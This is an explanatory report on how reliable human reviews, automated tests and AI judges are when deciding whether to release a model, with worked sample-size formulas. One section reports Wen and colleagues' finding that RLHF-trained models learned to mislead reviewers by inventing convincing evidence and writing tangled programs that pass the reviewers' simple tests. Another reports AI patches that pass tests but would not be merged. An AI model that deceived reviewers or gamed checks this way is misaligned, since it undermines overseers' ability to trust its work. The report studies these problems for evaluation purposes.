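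In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a study of whether such patches were good enough to use. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the benchmark's projects: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without knowing who or what had written each one. The main analysis used patches that had passed the tests and counted every failed patch as rejected. This seems fair, because when the maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 problems, they found an acceptable patch for only one of those problems.

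The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and that the projects had really merged, or added to their code. They accepted only 68% of them. Without these patches, METR might have treated every rejection of an AI patch as a fault in the patch, when some were due to the reviewers' own strictness or inconsistency. METR therefore adjusted each model's result:

adjusted merge rate = merge rate / 0.68

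For example, if the maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the problems, its adjusted rate is 0.34/0.68, or 50%. The grader's results needed no adjustment because all the human patches had passed its tests.

Before the adjustment, the models' average pass rate on the tests was 34.9 points higher than their average merge rate. Dividing the merge rates by 0.68 to allow for the reviewers' strictness raised their average by 10.7 points and narrowed the gap to 24.2. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of problems, while the share of their patches judged good enough to merge was about 23% before the adjustment and 33% after it.

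The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch. If they sometimes accept bad patches, the true share of good AI patches is lower than 33%. The 68% figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Given sampling error alone, it could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's published margins of error don't include this sampling error, but the gap is substantial at either end.

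METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met that standard. The AI models' adjusted scores were still roughly half their test scores, so the gap did not depend on maintainers rejecting patches over final details.

The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so the difference may come from the reviewer rather than the project. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks, and some may have recognised the human patches. The AI agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, which a human programmer usually has.

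The models are also old; the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and METR cautioned that later ones might do better. METR found only weak evidence that merge rates were improving more slowly than test scores, and the difference largely disappeared when it considered only models that were the best available when released.

A developer choosing among the five models by their test results would have picked Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the maintainers' decisions support that choice. METR estimated how long a task can be, in the time it takes a person, before each model's success rate falls to 50%. Sonnet 4.5 had the highest estimate on both measures, at about 50 minutes by the tests and 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. GPT-5 was second by the tests, at 39 minutes, but tied for last by the maintainers' decisions, at 2 minutes. These estimates are rough, and the order of the lower places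 could easily be wrong.

The developer would have been more likely to make a mistake in deciding how much to let the model do unsupervised. If the product had merged every patch that passed the tests, it would have accepted many patches that the maintainers rejected. Some were just untidy, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the original problem.

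## When is the small human review the one that errs?

METR had its four maintainers review patches that the projects had already merged, and they rejected about a third of them. Few human reviews are checked even this much. Most of the disagreements collected so far support the people who looked closely, partly because testers' false alarms are rarely reported. The best evidence against human review comes from studies that compared reviewers' judgments with those of better-informed people or with known correct answers.

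### Reviewers who can't judge the work

Crowdworkers, people paid online for small tasks, produced the official human ranking for Chinese-to-English translation in the 2020 WMT competition. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators recheck the leading entries and mark the errors. The penalty was 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, and 25 for a passage too garbled to analyse. Separate groups of professionals and crowdworkers also rated the same translations from 0 to 6. The table shows where each group ranked four of the ten translations.

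| Translation | Official crowd ratings | Crowd, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translator B | 9 (last) | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| DiDi NLP | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The official ratings covered only nine of the ten. The professionals produced almost the same ranking with two different methods. The crowds disagreed with the professionals and with each other, and the official crowd ranked a professional translator's work below all eight machine systems. The professionals and the crowd that used the 0–6 scale had the same instructions, so the difference between their results probably comes from the people. However, each passage also got three ratings from the professionals and only one from the crowd.

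Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers prefer literal translations, which are easy to check. One English-to-German entry was a deliberately free rewording by linguists. The official raters for this language pair, a mix of researchers and translators, ranked it last of ten, while the professionals ranked it third, above every machine translation.

Most of the automatic metrics entered that year agreed with the professionals more closely than the official human ratings did. On average, a metric ranked two machine systems in the same order as the professionals about 82% of the time for German and 72% for Chinese. A developer who overruled the metrics because the official raters disagreed with them would usually have made a worse decision.

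But once the human translations joined the comparison, agreement fell to 56% and 58%, little better than chance. The metrics could rank the machine systems against each other but mostly failed to rank the human translations above them, even though the human translations were better. Metrics might also underrate a model that improves on its predecessors in an unfamiliar way, so the case for metrics over amateurs is strongest when the candidates are similar.

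### Consistent reviewers can still be wrong

A developer can spot careless reviewers by their disagreements, but this check misses reviewers who all make the same mistake.

In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) used a public collection of 1,600 summaries, produced by 16 systems from the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had scored every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had an AI judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, do the same. The judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' scores and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Whether the judge appears reliable therefore depends on which group a developer compares it with.

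Each crowdworker's scores had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not clicking at random. The three experts predicted the crowd's scores no better than the judge did, so the judge's disagreement with the crowd was not due to a weak model. When Narayanan tried judges from the same family with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, agreement with the experts rose with size from 0.13 to 0.55, while agreement with the crowd stayed near zero.

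Statisticians call a measure reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. If any two raters have a correlation of r, the reliability of an average over k raters is

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For coherence, r was about 0.49 among the crowdworkers, which gives the panel of five a reliability of 0.83. The panel of three experts had a reliability of 0.79. Both panels were reliable by the usual standards, and ten crowdworkers would have reached 0.91.

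The formula doesn't account for quality. If all five raters give higher marks to summaries of interesting news, they will agree with one another whether or not the summaries are good, and adding five more raters with the same habit will raise the reliability further. Low reliability does limit validity, since a measure's correlation with the truth can't exceed the square root of its reliability. For this crowd that limit is 0.91, but its real validity could be anywhere below that, including zero. AI judges that share their errors have the same problem.

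Narayanan also found that the article being summarized accounted for 11–16% of the variation in the crowd's scores, while the system that wrote the summary accounted for about 1%, roughly what chance alone would produce. The system accounted for 18–34% of the variation in the experts' scores. A release decision compares systems, so this crowd's average score would have been almost no help in making one, however well the crowd's members agreed.

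None of this proves the experts right. They scored the summaries twice, the second time after seeing one another's first scores. In the first round they agreed slightly less than the crowdworkers did (0.41 against 0.49 on a standard measure of agreement). In the second, their agreement rose to 0.71. Some of them may have noticed something they had missed, and others may just have given way to a colleague, but we can't tell which from the figures. Testers who discuss a model before writing down their impressions will appear to agree just as closely, which is a good reason for bolt.new's practice of keeping first impressions private.

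Narayanan concludes only that the two panels are not interchangeable, and the study covers just one collection of summaries and one family of judges. Still, together with the translation study, it shows that human reviews are not all the same kind of evidence.

### Reviewers the model has learned to persuade

Competent reviewers can also fail if training has made a model's mistakes harder to see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this by training small language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using rewards that stood in for human approval.

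On one task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The reviewers, 35 native English speakers used to this kind of reading, had three minutes with the passage to decide which option was right. On the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write and run their own tests. Reviewers on both tasks didn't know whether an answer came from before or after the training, and they earned more money for correct decisions.

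| Task | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward learned from Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, reward built for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models had barely become more accurate on either task. With the reward built for the question task, reviewers were wrong 58.5% of the time in a choice between two answers, more often than if they had guessed at random.

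Suppose reviewers spot-check a new model against the old one before release. Each model writes a correct program half the time, and the reviewers approve 80% of the correct programs from either. If they also approve 30% of the old model's wrong programs and 48% of the new model's, they will approve 55% of the old model's work and 64% of the new model's. They will report a nine-point improvement although the models are equally accurate, and reading more programs will only make them more confident in this false result.

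Wen and colleagues found that, on the questions, the trained models had learned to make up convincing evidence, such as statistics with a false source, and to argue for one answer throughout, whereas the untrained model might start by defending option A and end by defending B. The trained models' programs were harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so reviewers stopped trying to follow them and relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of these. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort.

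The programming result is less surprising given how the model was trained. A pilot study had found that reviewers wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. In effect, they trained it to pass the kind of tests reviewers would run. A developer can do the same by accident if it turns each complaint from its testers into a training signal and then asks the same testers whether the next model is better.

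Wen and colleagues observe that developers can usually tell when a model is exploiting a score by looking at a few examples, but warn that developers might be fooled in this case too. But the answer key for the questions came from people who read the passages without a time limit, so the study is stronger evidence against three-minute reviews than against human judgement. The models were also small by today's standards, with 7 billion parameters, and the ones trained on true correctness instead of apparent correctness misled people far less.

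Evidence from much stronger models is mixed. In 2026, maintainers in a METR study rejected many AI patches that had passed the tests on projects they knew well, so experts can still find faults in work that looks plausible. But METR had no measure of correctness beyond the maintainers' opinions, so its study could show that the tests were too lenient, not whether the maintainers were too.

### Faults that tests and staff both missed

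Sometimes a problem shows up in neither the automated scores nor the human review. Anthropic has published two accounts of this happening with Claude. Neither concerned the release of a new model, but the checks that failed were the kinds a developer would use to decide on one.

The first began in August 2025. Anthropic ordinarily ran benchmarks on its changes, had engineers spot-check them, and tried them on a small group of users before releasing them to everyone. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three faults that these checks missed in the systems that run Anthropic's models. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer documents. A routine change on 29 August made the misrouting more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. The other two faults disturbed how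 the models picked each word, and one of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

The benchmarks missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A spot check was also likely to miss it. Someone who sent Sonnet 4 fifty separate requests in mid-August had about a one-in-three chance of reaching a wrong server at least once, and nothing would have marked the answer as coming from there. Another fault was so erratic that the same prompt could fail once and work the next time. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

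Users noticed the drop in quality, and by late August developers were posting examples of poor answers on Reddit, X and YouTube, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Some suspected Anthropic of throttling the models or quietly swapping them. Quality had fallen, but Anthropic attributed this to bugs instead. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), it thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate them.

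Unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers write for individual pieces of code, may have been a better remedy than improved spot checks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a programmer, Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of them. Unit tests show whether a component does what it should without anyone having to judge Claude's answers, and neither a preference score nor a perceptive reader is a good substitute for them.

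Anthropic published the second account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, in April 2026. It followed six weeks of complaints about the company's programming tool, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Like the first, this case had three causes, and the human checks failed differently in each.

On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of thinking the model did before answering, because long delays had made the tool appear to freeze. Its tests had correctly predicted a slight loss of intelligence and much faster answers. The company wrongly thought users would welcome this trade-off, and it reversed the change on 7 April.

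A bug introduced on 26 March affected Claude Code sessions that users resumed after more than an hour away. The tool was supposed to discard the model's old reasoning once, to save money, but it kept doing so at every later turn, so Claude continued working without a record of why it had chosen its current course. Several human and automated code reviews missed the bug, as did several kinds of software test and the staff who used the tool in their own work. A tester who used Claude Code for only forty minutes could not have seen it. Staff who returned to a session after more than an hour might have, but an unrelated display change hid the bug in most of their sessions, and an internal experiment also made it harder to reproduce. After complaints came in, engineers still took more than a week to find the cause.

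On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt telling Claude to limit its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and the text between its actions to 25 words. Weeks of internal testing and the evaluations the company chose to run had found no problem. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

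That last case supports automated scores most strongly. If the evaluation counted completed tasks, a 3% drop means at most three extra failures per hundred tasks. Nobody would notice that over a few weeks of ordinary work, when the tasks differ from day to day and some would have failed anyway. The first evaluations missed the drop because they were too narrow, and the solution was a wider set of scores rather than more attentive people.

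The session memory bug supports a different lesson, that the staff were not testing what customers had. Anthropic has since promised that more of its employees will use the exact public version of the tool. It also had its own models review the faulty code. When given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not, so some of the review work that people failed at may soon be easier to automate.

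User complaints started both inquiries, and Anthropic says specific, reproducible examples from users finally allowed it to find the 2026 faults. In both years, though, Anthropic had trouble telling the early reports from the usual complaints, and people also complain about models that haven't changed, as Arena's voters did. Those mistaken complaints don't lead to postmortems because there is no bug to find, so we can't judge from these two inquiries how reliable user complaints are in general.

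### Expert judgement and formulas

Psychologists have argued about a similar conflict for seventy years. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl compared experts' predictions about people with those of simple formulas, and the formulas almost always did at least as well. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, combined 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and the experts in 6–16%, with the two about level in the rest. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found statistical methods modestly more accurate.

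This is the strongest general reason to distrust a committee that sees good scores, listens to an uneasy tester and decides by intuition. But two things weaken the comparison with a model release.

Preference scores differ from the formulas that did so well, which predicted outcomes that somebody could later check, such as whether a patient relapsed. A reward model predicts which answer a person will pick, and nobody has fitted one to a long list of releases that turned out well or badly. Language models are also trained for months to raise their scores, unlike the patients those formulas assessed.

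The studies also tested how people combine information, not how they collect it. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl describe a contest in which the expert and the formula start from the same data, which can include interviewers' ratings. A formula can therefore use human impressions. The finding is evidence against a manager weighing the tester's rating by feel, but it doesn't settle whether the tester should give a rating.

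Meehl allowed an exception. Suppose an equation gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but the family doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. It would be unreasonable to stick with the equation, because the broken leg is easy to verify, nearly settles the question, and is too rare for anyone to have built it into the equation.

Some faults in this report's earlier cases are broken legs in this sense. A translator that writes formal Arabic when the customer asked for Egyptian Arabic has failed, whatever its average score, and so has a picture of a woman with three arms. To overrule a score on such grounds, a reviewer needs only the output and the request. A tester's feeling that a model is slightly off is not a broken leg, but it may lead someone to find one. If OpenAI had counted how many bad business plans the old and new GPT-4o each praised,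 it would have had a fact to weigh against its A/B test.

People can misuse the exception by seeing broken legs everywhere, and even a skilled reviewer can do harm by overriding the formula too often. Suppose a formula makes the right decision 80 times in 100, and a reviewer reverses 20 of its decisions, including 8 of the 20 wrong ones. That is twice as many errors as 20 random reversals would catch on average. But the reviewer has also spoiled 12 correct decisions, so only 76 are now right. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, an override is worthwhile only when the formula is more likely wrong than right in that case.

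### Can model testers develop good intuition?

Whether a tester can meet that standard depends partly on how the tester learned to judge. Daniel Kahneman, who documented errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled people making decisions at work, were psychologists from opposing camps. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed on two conditions for trusting professional intuition. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the person must have had a proper chance to learn those regularities through long practice and good feedback.

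For judging a single output, many reviewers probably meet both conditions. A professional translator has seen thousands of mistranslations and had editors correct them. A maintainer who accepts a bad patch finds out when something breaks. The lawyers Harvey brought in to test Claude have presumably learned the consequences of badly drafted clauses in the same way. When such people say that a particular answer is wrong, there is good reason to trust their intuition.

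Predicting how a whole release will turn out is much harder to learn. Even a tester who had worked on all five of OpenAI's major GPT-4o updates would have had only five chances to learn, compared with the thousands a translator gets. The feedback is also lopsided, because testers who persuade the company to withhold a model never find out whether users would have been happy with it. If the company overrules them and nothing obvious goes wrong, they may decide that they were mistaken or that real harm went unmeasured, and either conclusion does little to improve their judgement.

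The cues that testers rely on also change. Smoke means much the same thing to a firefighter from one year to the next, but a developer who learns that testers distrust some habit will train the next model to drop it. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the programs the model wrote after training contained fewer of the common mistakes that reviewers looked for first, but were correct no more often. A tester's experience with last year's models can therefore be misleading when the tester is most confident in it.

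The same tester can deserve a lot of trust on one question and little on another. People get plenty of practice at judging what is on the page, such as whether a reply praises a plan that would lose money. But "Users will hate this model" is a forecast, and hardly anyone has had the feedback to become good at making it. The tester's confidence is little help in telling the two apart, since feeling sure is not a reliable sign of being right, as Kahneman and Klein warn.

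## How many outputs must people examine?

Even a tester who recognises every fault can find only those that appear in the outputs they examine. A few dozen outputs are usually enough to find a common fault. Finding out which of two models people prefer takes hundreds of human judgements, sometimes thousands. Developers can also use a small human-reviewed sample to correct an automated score computed on many more outputs, though this often saves less than half the work.

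### Finding a fault

Suppose a fault affects a share p of a model's outputs, and a tester examines n outputs chosen at random. The chance that the fault appears in at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fault occurs in 5% of outputs, people need to examine 59 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. They need to examine 299 for a fault that occurs in 1% of outputs, and about 3,000 for one that occurs in 0.1%. Examining 50 outputs gives them a 92% chance of seeing the 5% fault, about a 40% chance for the 1% fault and a 5% chance for the 0.1% fault.

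Often the tester finds nothing, and the developer wants to know how common the fault could still be. Doctors face the same problem when nobody in a small trial suffers a particular side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the highest rate that remains plausible after n patients without a case:

upper limit = 1 − α^(1/n)

At 95% confidence (α = 0.05), a fault that doesn't appear in 50 outputs could still affect up to 5.8% of outputs, and one that doesn't appear in 100 could affect up to 3.0%. For samples above 30, this upper limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of outputs examined. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* calls this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators prefer the rule in their guidance to rates based on spontaneous reports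 when a side effect is first discovered after a drug's launch. Such reports can't show how often a problem occurs, and neither can the pictures that users posted of Stable Diffusion 3's malformed bodies.

The usual margin of error, 1.96√(q(1 − q)/n), where q is the observed share of faulty outputs, works badly here. If people examine 50 outputs and find no faults, q is zero and so is the margin, which wrongly implies that the model is certain never to produce a faulty output. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against such margins for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items, because they usually make the result look far more certain than it is.

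Very small samples can be useful when the fault used to be common. Carter and Woolson give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that can permanently damage the hearing of up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. If seven patients take a protective treatment alongside the drug and none loses hearing, we can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. A developer can check a repair in the same way. If the old model misspelled the lettering in 31% of pictures, seven pictures without misspellings suggest that the new model makes the error less often, although its rate could still be as high as 28%.

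These figures assume that the tester notices the fault whenever it appears. If the tester notices it with probability s, then p in the first formula becomes sp, and the rule of three becomes 3/(sn). In Wen and colleagues' experiment, reviewers caught only about 52% of the trained model's wrong programs. At that rate, finding a fault that appears in 5% of outputs takes 114 outputs instead of 59. If the tester can't perceive the fault, examining more outputs doesn't help.

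A model may also have many uncommon faults. If it has ten, each affecting a different 1% of outputs, someone who examines 59 outputs will almost certainly see at least one fault but has only a 45% chance of seeing any particular one. On average, they will find four or five of the ten. If the developer fixes only those before release, the other five or six will remain.

Random sampling finds faults slowly when only certain requests trigger them. In the earlier example based on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, one prompt in 100 asked for a person lying down. A tester drawing prompts at random would need 299 to be 95% sure of getting at least one of these, but a tester who suspected the problem could write one in seconds. One picture of a woman with an arm growing out of her knee is then enough to prove the fault exists.

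Targeted probing doesn't show how often users will encounter the fault. To estimate that, the developer could sample from its logs ten real requests for pictures of people lying down. If eight of the ten pictures come out malformed, and such requests make up 1% of all requests, the fault affects about 0.8% of pictures. With only ten pictures, the failure rate on these requests could be anywhere from 44% to 97%, but that is still only 0.4% to 1.0% of all pictures. The tester's own prompts wouldn't work for this estimate, because testers tend to write harder prompts than users do.

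Showing that a fault has become more common takes more work. Suppose reviewers find three faulty outputs among 100 from the new model and none among 100 from the old one. If the two models were equally prone to the fault, all three cases would come from the new model about one time in eight. With five cases, that chance falls to about 3%. Reviewers who examine only the new model's outputs can't make this comparison, and may blame it for a fault that was just as common in the old one.

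### Comparing two models

To find out which model people prefer, a developer shows reviewers pairs of answers and counts how often the new model wins. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of judgements this takes:

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² / (4δ²)

Here δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%. The value of z₁ depends on how often the developer is willing to find a difference where none exists, and is 1.96 for the usual 5%. The value of z₂ depends on the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a difference that exists, and is 0.84 for the usual 80%. With these values, n is about 1.96/δ². The test needs about 49 judgements to detect a true win rate of 70%, 196 for 60%, and 785 for 55%.

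Only decisive judgements count. If reviewers call 30% of the pairs a tie, they have to look at 280 pairs to reach 196 decisions.

The table shows what a random sample of each size can achieve. n is the number of outputs in the second column and the number of decisive comparisons in the third.

| n | Smallest fault with a 95% chance of appearing | Smallest true win rate detectable with 80% power |
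|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 81% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 70% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 64% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 54% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 53% |

Wen and colleagues' reviewers spent about nine minutes on each program. At that pace, examining 59 programs for a common fault takes about nine hours, while comparing 785 pairs of programs takes about 235 hours.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* emphasises that a comparison may find no difference simply because it was too small. Small comparisons that do find a difference exaggerate its size. With 50 judgements, the new model must win at least 33 (66%) for the result to be statistically significant. If its true win rate is 55%, this happens about 8% of the time, and the result then overstates the win rate by at least 11 points.

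The paper suggests running a small pilot to estimate δ before deciding on n. A pilot can help distinguish a huge difference from a slight one, but a win rate estimated from 50 judgements has a standard error of 7 points, so a true rate of 55% could easily come out as 48% or 62%. It is safer to choose the smallest difference that would change the release decision and calculate n from that.

If the new model is cheaper to run, a tie may be good enough, and the developer only has to rule out a serious loss. If people truly like the two models equally, ruling out a win rate below 45% for the new model, with 95% confidence and 80% power, takes about 620 judgements. A reviewer who reads 50 pairs and reports that the models "seem about the same" has far too little evidence to rule out a loss of that size.

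Ranking many systems takes even more judgements. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) used simulations to plan a contest among 24 systems that turn recordings into written music. Under cautious assumptions, the contest needed at least 80 participants, each making 30 comparisons, to have a 90% chance of recovering the right ranking. The study collected 3,180 judgements from 106 people.

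Reviewers can also give each answer a mark instead of choosing a winner. In that case Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both models the same prompts and analysing the difference in marks on each prompt. The number of prompts needed is then

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (variance of the differences) / (difference in average marks)²

Using the same prompts for both models helps because some prompts are hard for both, and subtracting one mark from the other removes that shared difficulty. If the two models' marks have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the number of prompts needed. Small differences still take many prompts to detect. Miller calculates that detecting a gap of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 takes about 969 questions if the differences have a variance of 1/9.

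### Repeated prompts, long conversations and few reviewers

All of this assumes that the judgements are independent, which in most human reviews they aren't. Reviewers often share prompts, and one person may make dozens of judgements. If the judgements come in groups of m, and any two in the same group have a correlation of ρ, then n judgements are worth only

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

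Statisticians call the denominator the design effect. The same arithmetic reduced Kohli's nine AI judges to about two.

Suppose ten reviewers each judge the same 20 pairs of answers, which makes 200 judgements. If two judgements of the same pair have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7, so the 200 judgements are equivalent to about 54 independent ones. The review can then reliably detect a win rate only if it is about 70% or higher, though a developer who treats all 200 judgements as independent may believe it can detect 60%.

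Miller measured the size of this effect on standard tests, using Anthropic's models. One test, MGSM, consists of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The standard error of its score was 1.88 times what it would have been if the 2,500 questions were unrelated. The design effect is the square of that ratio, about 3.5, so the test gave only as much precision as about 700 independent questions. Another test, DROP, asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text and gave as much precision as about 1,000 independent questions. On a third, RACE-H, which also asks several questions about each passage, the standard error rose by only 10%. The correlation varies too much between tests for a developer to assume a value, so the developer should estimate it from earlier reviews.

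Asking a model the same question again is an easy way to get more outputs, but it soon adds little information. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Collecting six answers to each question instead of one reduces the variance of the average score by 5/9. In that case, a reviewer who reads six answers to each of 50 prompts reads 300 outputs but learns only about as much as from one answer to each of 112 prompts. However many answers the reviewer reads per prompt, the 50 prompts can't provide more information than one answer to each of 150 prompts.

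Reading long conversations wastes effort in the same way, because a model that starts flattering a user will probably continue. Suppose a tester reads ten conversations with 20 replies each. If the correlation between replies in a conversation is 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, and the 200 replies provide about as much information as 19 independent ones. The tester should therefore count conversations rather than replies, but still has to read some conversations to the end because certain faults appear only there.

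The number of reviewers on a small panel limits how much information it can provide, however many outputs each person reads. Suppose four reviewers judge 50 different pairs each, and two judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.1 because that person tends to like one model's style. The design effect is 5.9, so the 200 judgements carry about as much information as 34 independent ones. Even if the four read thousands of pairs, the effective sample would approach but never exceed 4/0.1, or 40. If twenty reviewers judged ten pairs each, the effective sample from the same 200 judgements would be about 105.

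If the four reviewers all judge the same 50 pairs, the effective sample shrinks because judgements of the same pair are correlated, and so are judgements by the same reviewer. With the correlations used above, the design effect becomes 1 + 3 × 0.3 + 49 × 0.1, or 6.8, so the 200 judgements are equivalent to about 29 independent ones.

Having a small panel matters more when judging taste than when judging obvious faults, because reviewers rarely disagree about such faults. One careful person can therefore estimate how often an image model draws extra limbs, but cannot establish which model most people prefer.

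### Correcting a large score with a small review

Few developers can afford 785 careful comparisons for every release, but an AI judge can make thousands in an hour. The judge may be biased, so the developer has people review a random sample of the same comparisons, measures how far the judge was off, and subtracts the error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this idea, which survey statisticians had long used for averages, into a general method. For an average, the formula is

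corrected estimate = average score − average of (score − human judgement)

The first average covers the outputs that only the judge has scored. The second covers the outputs that people have reviewed too.

Suppose an AI judge compares two models on 10,200 prompts and people judge a random 200 of those pairs. On the other 10,000, the judge favours the new model 56% of the time. On the 200 that people reviewed, the judge favours it 57% of the time and people favour it 51% of the time. The judge has therefore overrated the new model by about 6 points, and the corrected estimate is 56 − 6, or 50%. The judge's result is a point higher on the 200 pairs than on the rest, which indicates that those pairs happened to suit the new model slightly. This is why the corrected estimate is a point lower than the people's 51%.

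The 95% margin of error is

1.96 √(variance of (score − human judgement)/n + variance of score/N)

where n is the number of outputs that people reviewed and N the number that only the judge scored. If the judge and the people disagreed on 30 of the 200 pairs, the margin is 5.4 points, compared with 6.9 from the human judgements alone. The judge's 10,000 comparisons have made 200 human judgements worth about 330.

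A poor judge can make the estimate worse than human judgements alone, because its disagreements with people add noise. A refinement of the method prevents this by multiplying the judge's scores by a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to make the margin as small as possible. In the example, the best weight is about 0.7, which narrows the margin to 5.0 points, the same as human judgements alone would give on about 390 pairs. If the judge were useless, the best weight would be 0 and the estimate would use only the human judgements.

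Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses a closely related method, the doubly robust estimator, to plan the size of the human review in advance. It works in four steps:

1. The AI judge scores all N outputs.
2. The developer picks outputs for human review at random, giving each output a known chance π of selection.
3. A statistical model uses the judge's scores to predict what a person would say about every output.
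4. The developer averages the predictions after correcting each reviewed output's prediction by (human rating − prediction)/π.

Dividing by π makes each reviewed output also represent the ones nobody reviewed. Suppose the predicted rating for each of ten similar outputs is 3.6 out of 5, but people would give each of them 3.0. One of the ten goes to a reviewer, so π is 0.1 and that output's corrected value is 3.6 + (3.0 − 3.6)/0.1 = −2.4. This value makes no sense as a rating for a single output, but adding it to the nine uncorrected predictions of 3.6 gives 30, so the average is the correct 3.0.

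The method is "doubly robust" because the answer is right on average if either the predictions or the selection chances are right. The developer sets the selection chances, so bad predictions widen the margin of error without biasing the result. Letting testers examine whatever catches their interest is a good way to find faults, but the results are poorly suited to correcting a score, because the guarantee no longer holds when nobody knows how likely each output was to be chosen.

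Kim's formula for the number of human ratings can be rearranged as

n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

The target n* is the number of human ratings the developer would need without a judge. R² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's scores explain. If the target is 200 ratings, the judge scores 2,000 outputs and R² is 0.7, the number of human ratings needed, n, is 600/9.3, or about 65. The table shows how many human ratings would match the target of 200 for other values.

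| R² | 400 outputs scored | 2,000 outputs scored | Minimum, however many are scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 190 | 182 | 180 |
| 0.3 | 165 | 145 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 134 | 106 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 37 | 22 | 20 |

People must rate at least n*(1 − R²) outputs, however many the judge scores, because more scoring improves only the part of the ratings that the judge can predict. An R² of 0.7 is also hard to reach, since it requires a correlation of about 0.84. The AI judge in Narayanan's study of summaries had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts, an R² of 0.3, so a developer using it would need about 145 expert ratings to match 200 without it. Its correlation with the crowdworkers was 0.04, so it would save practically none of their ratings.

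The developer has to estimate R² from a pilot, and Kim warns that a small or unrepresentative pilot may overstate R² and leave the review too small. The simplest precaution is to plan with a lower value than the pilot estimate. The method also treats the human ratings as correct, so any reviewer bias carries over into the corrected score.

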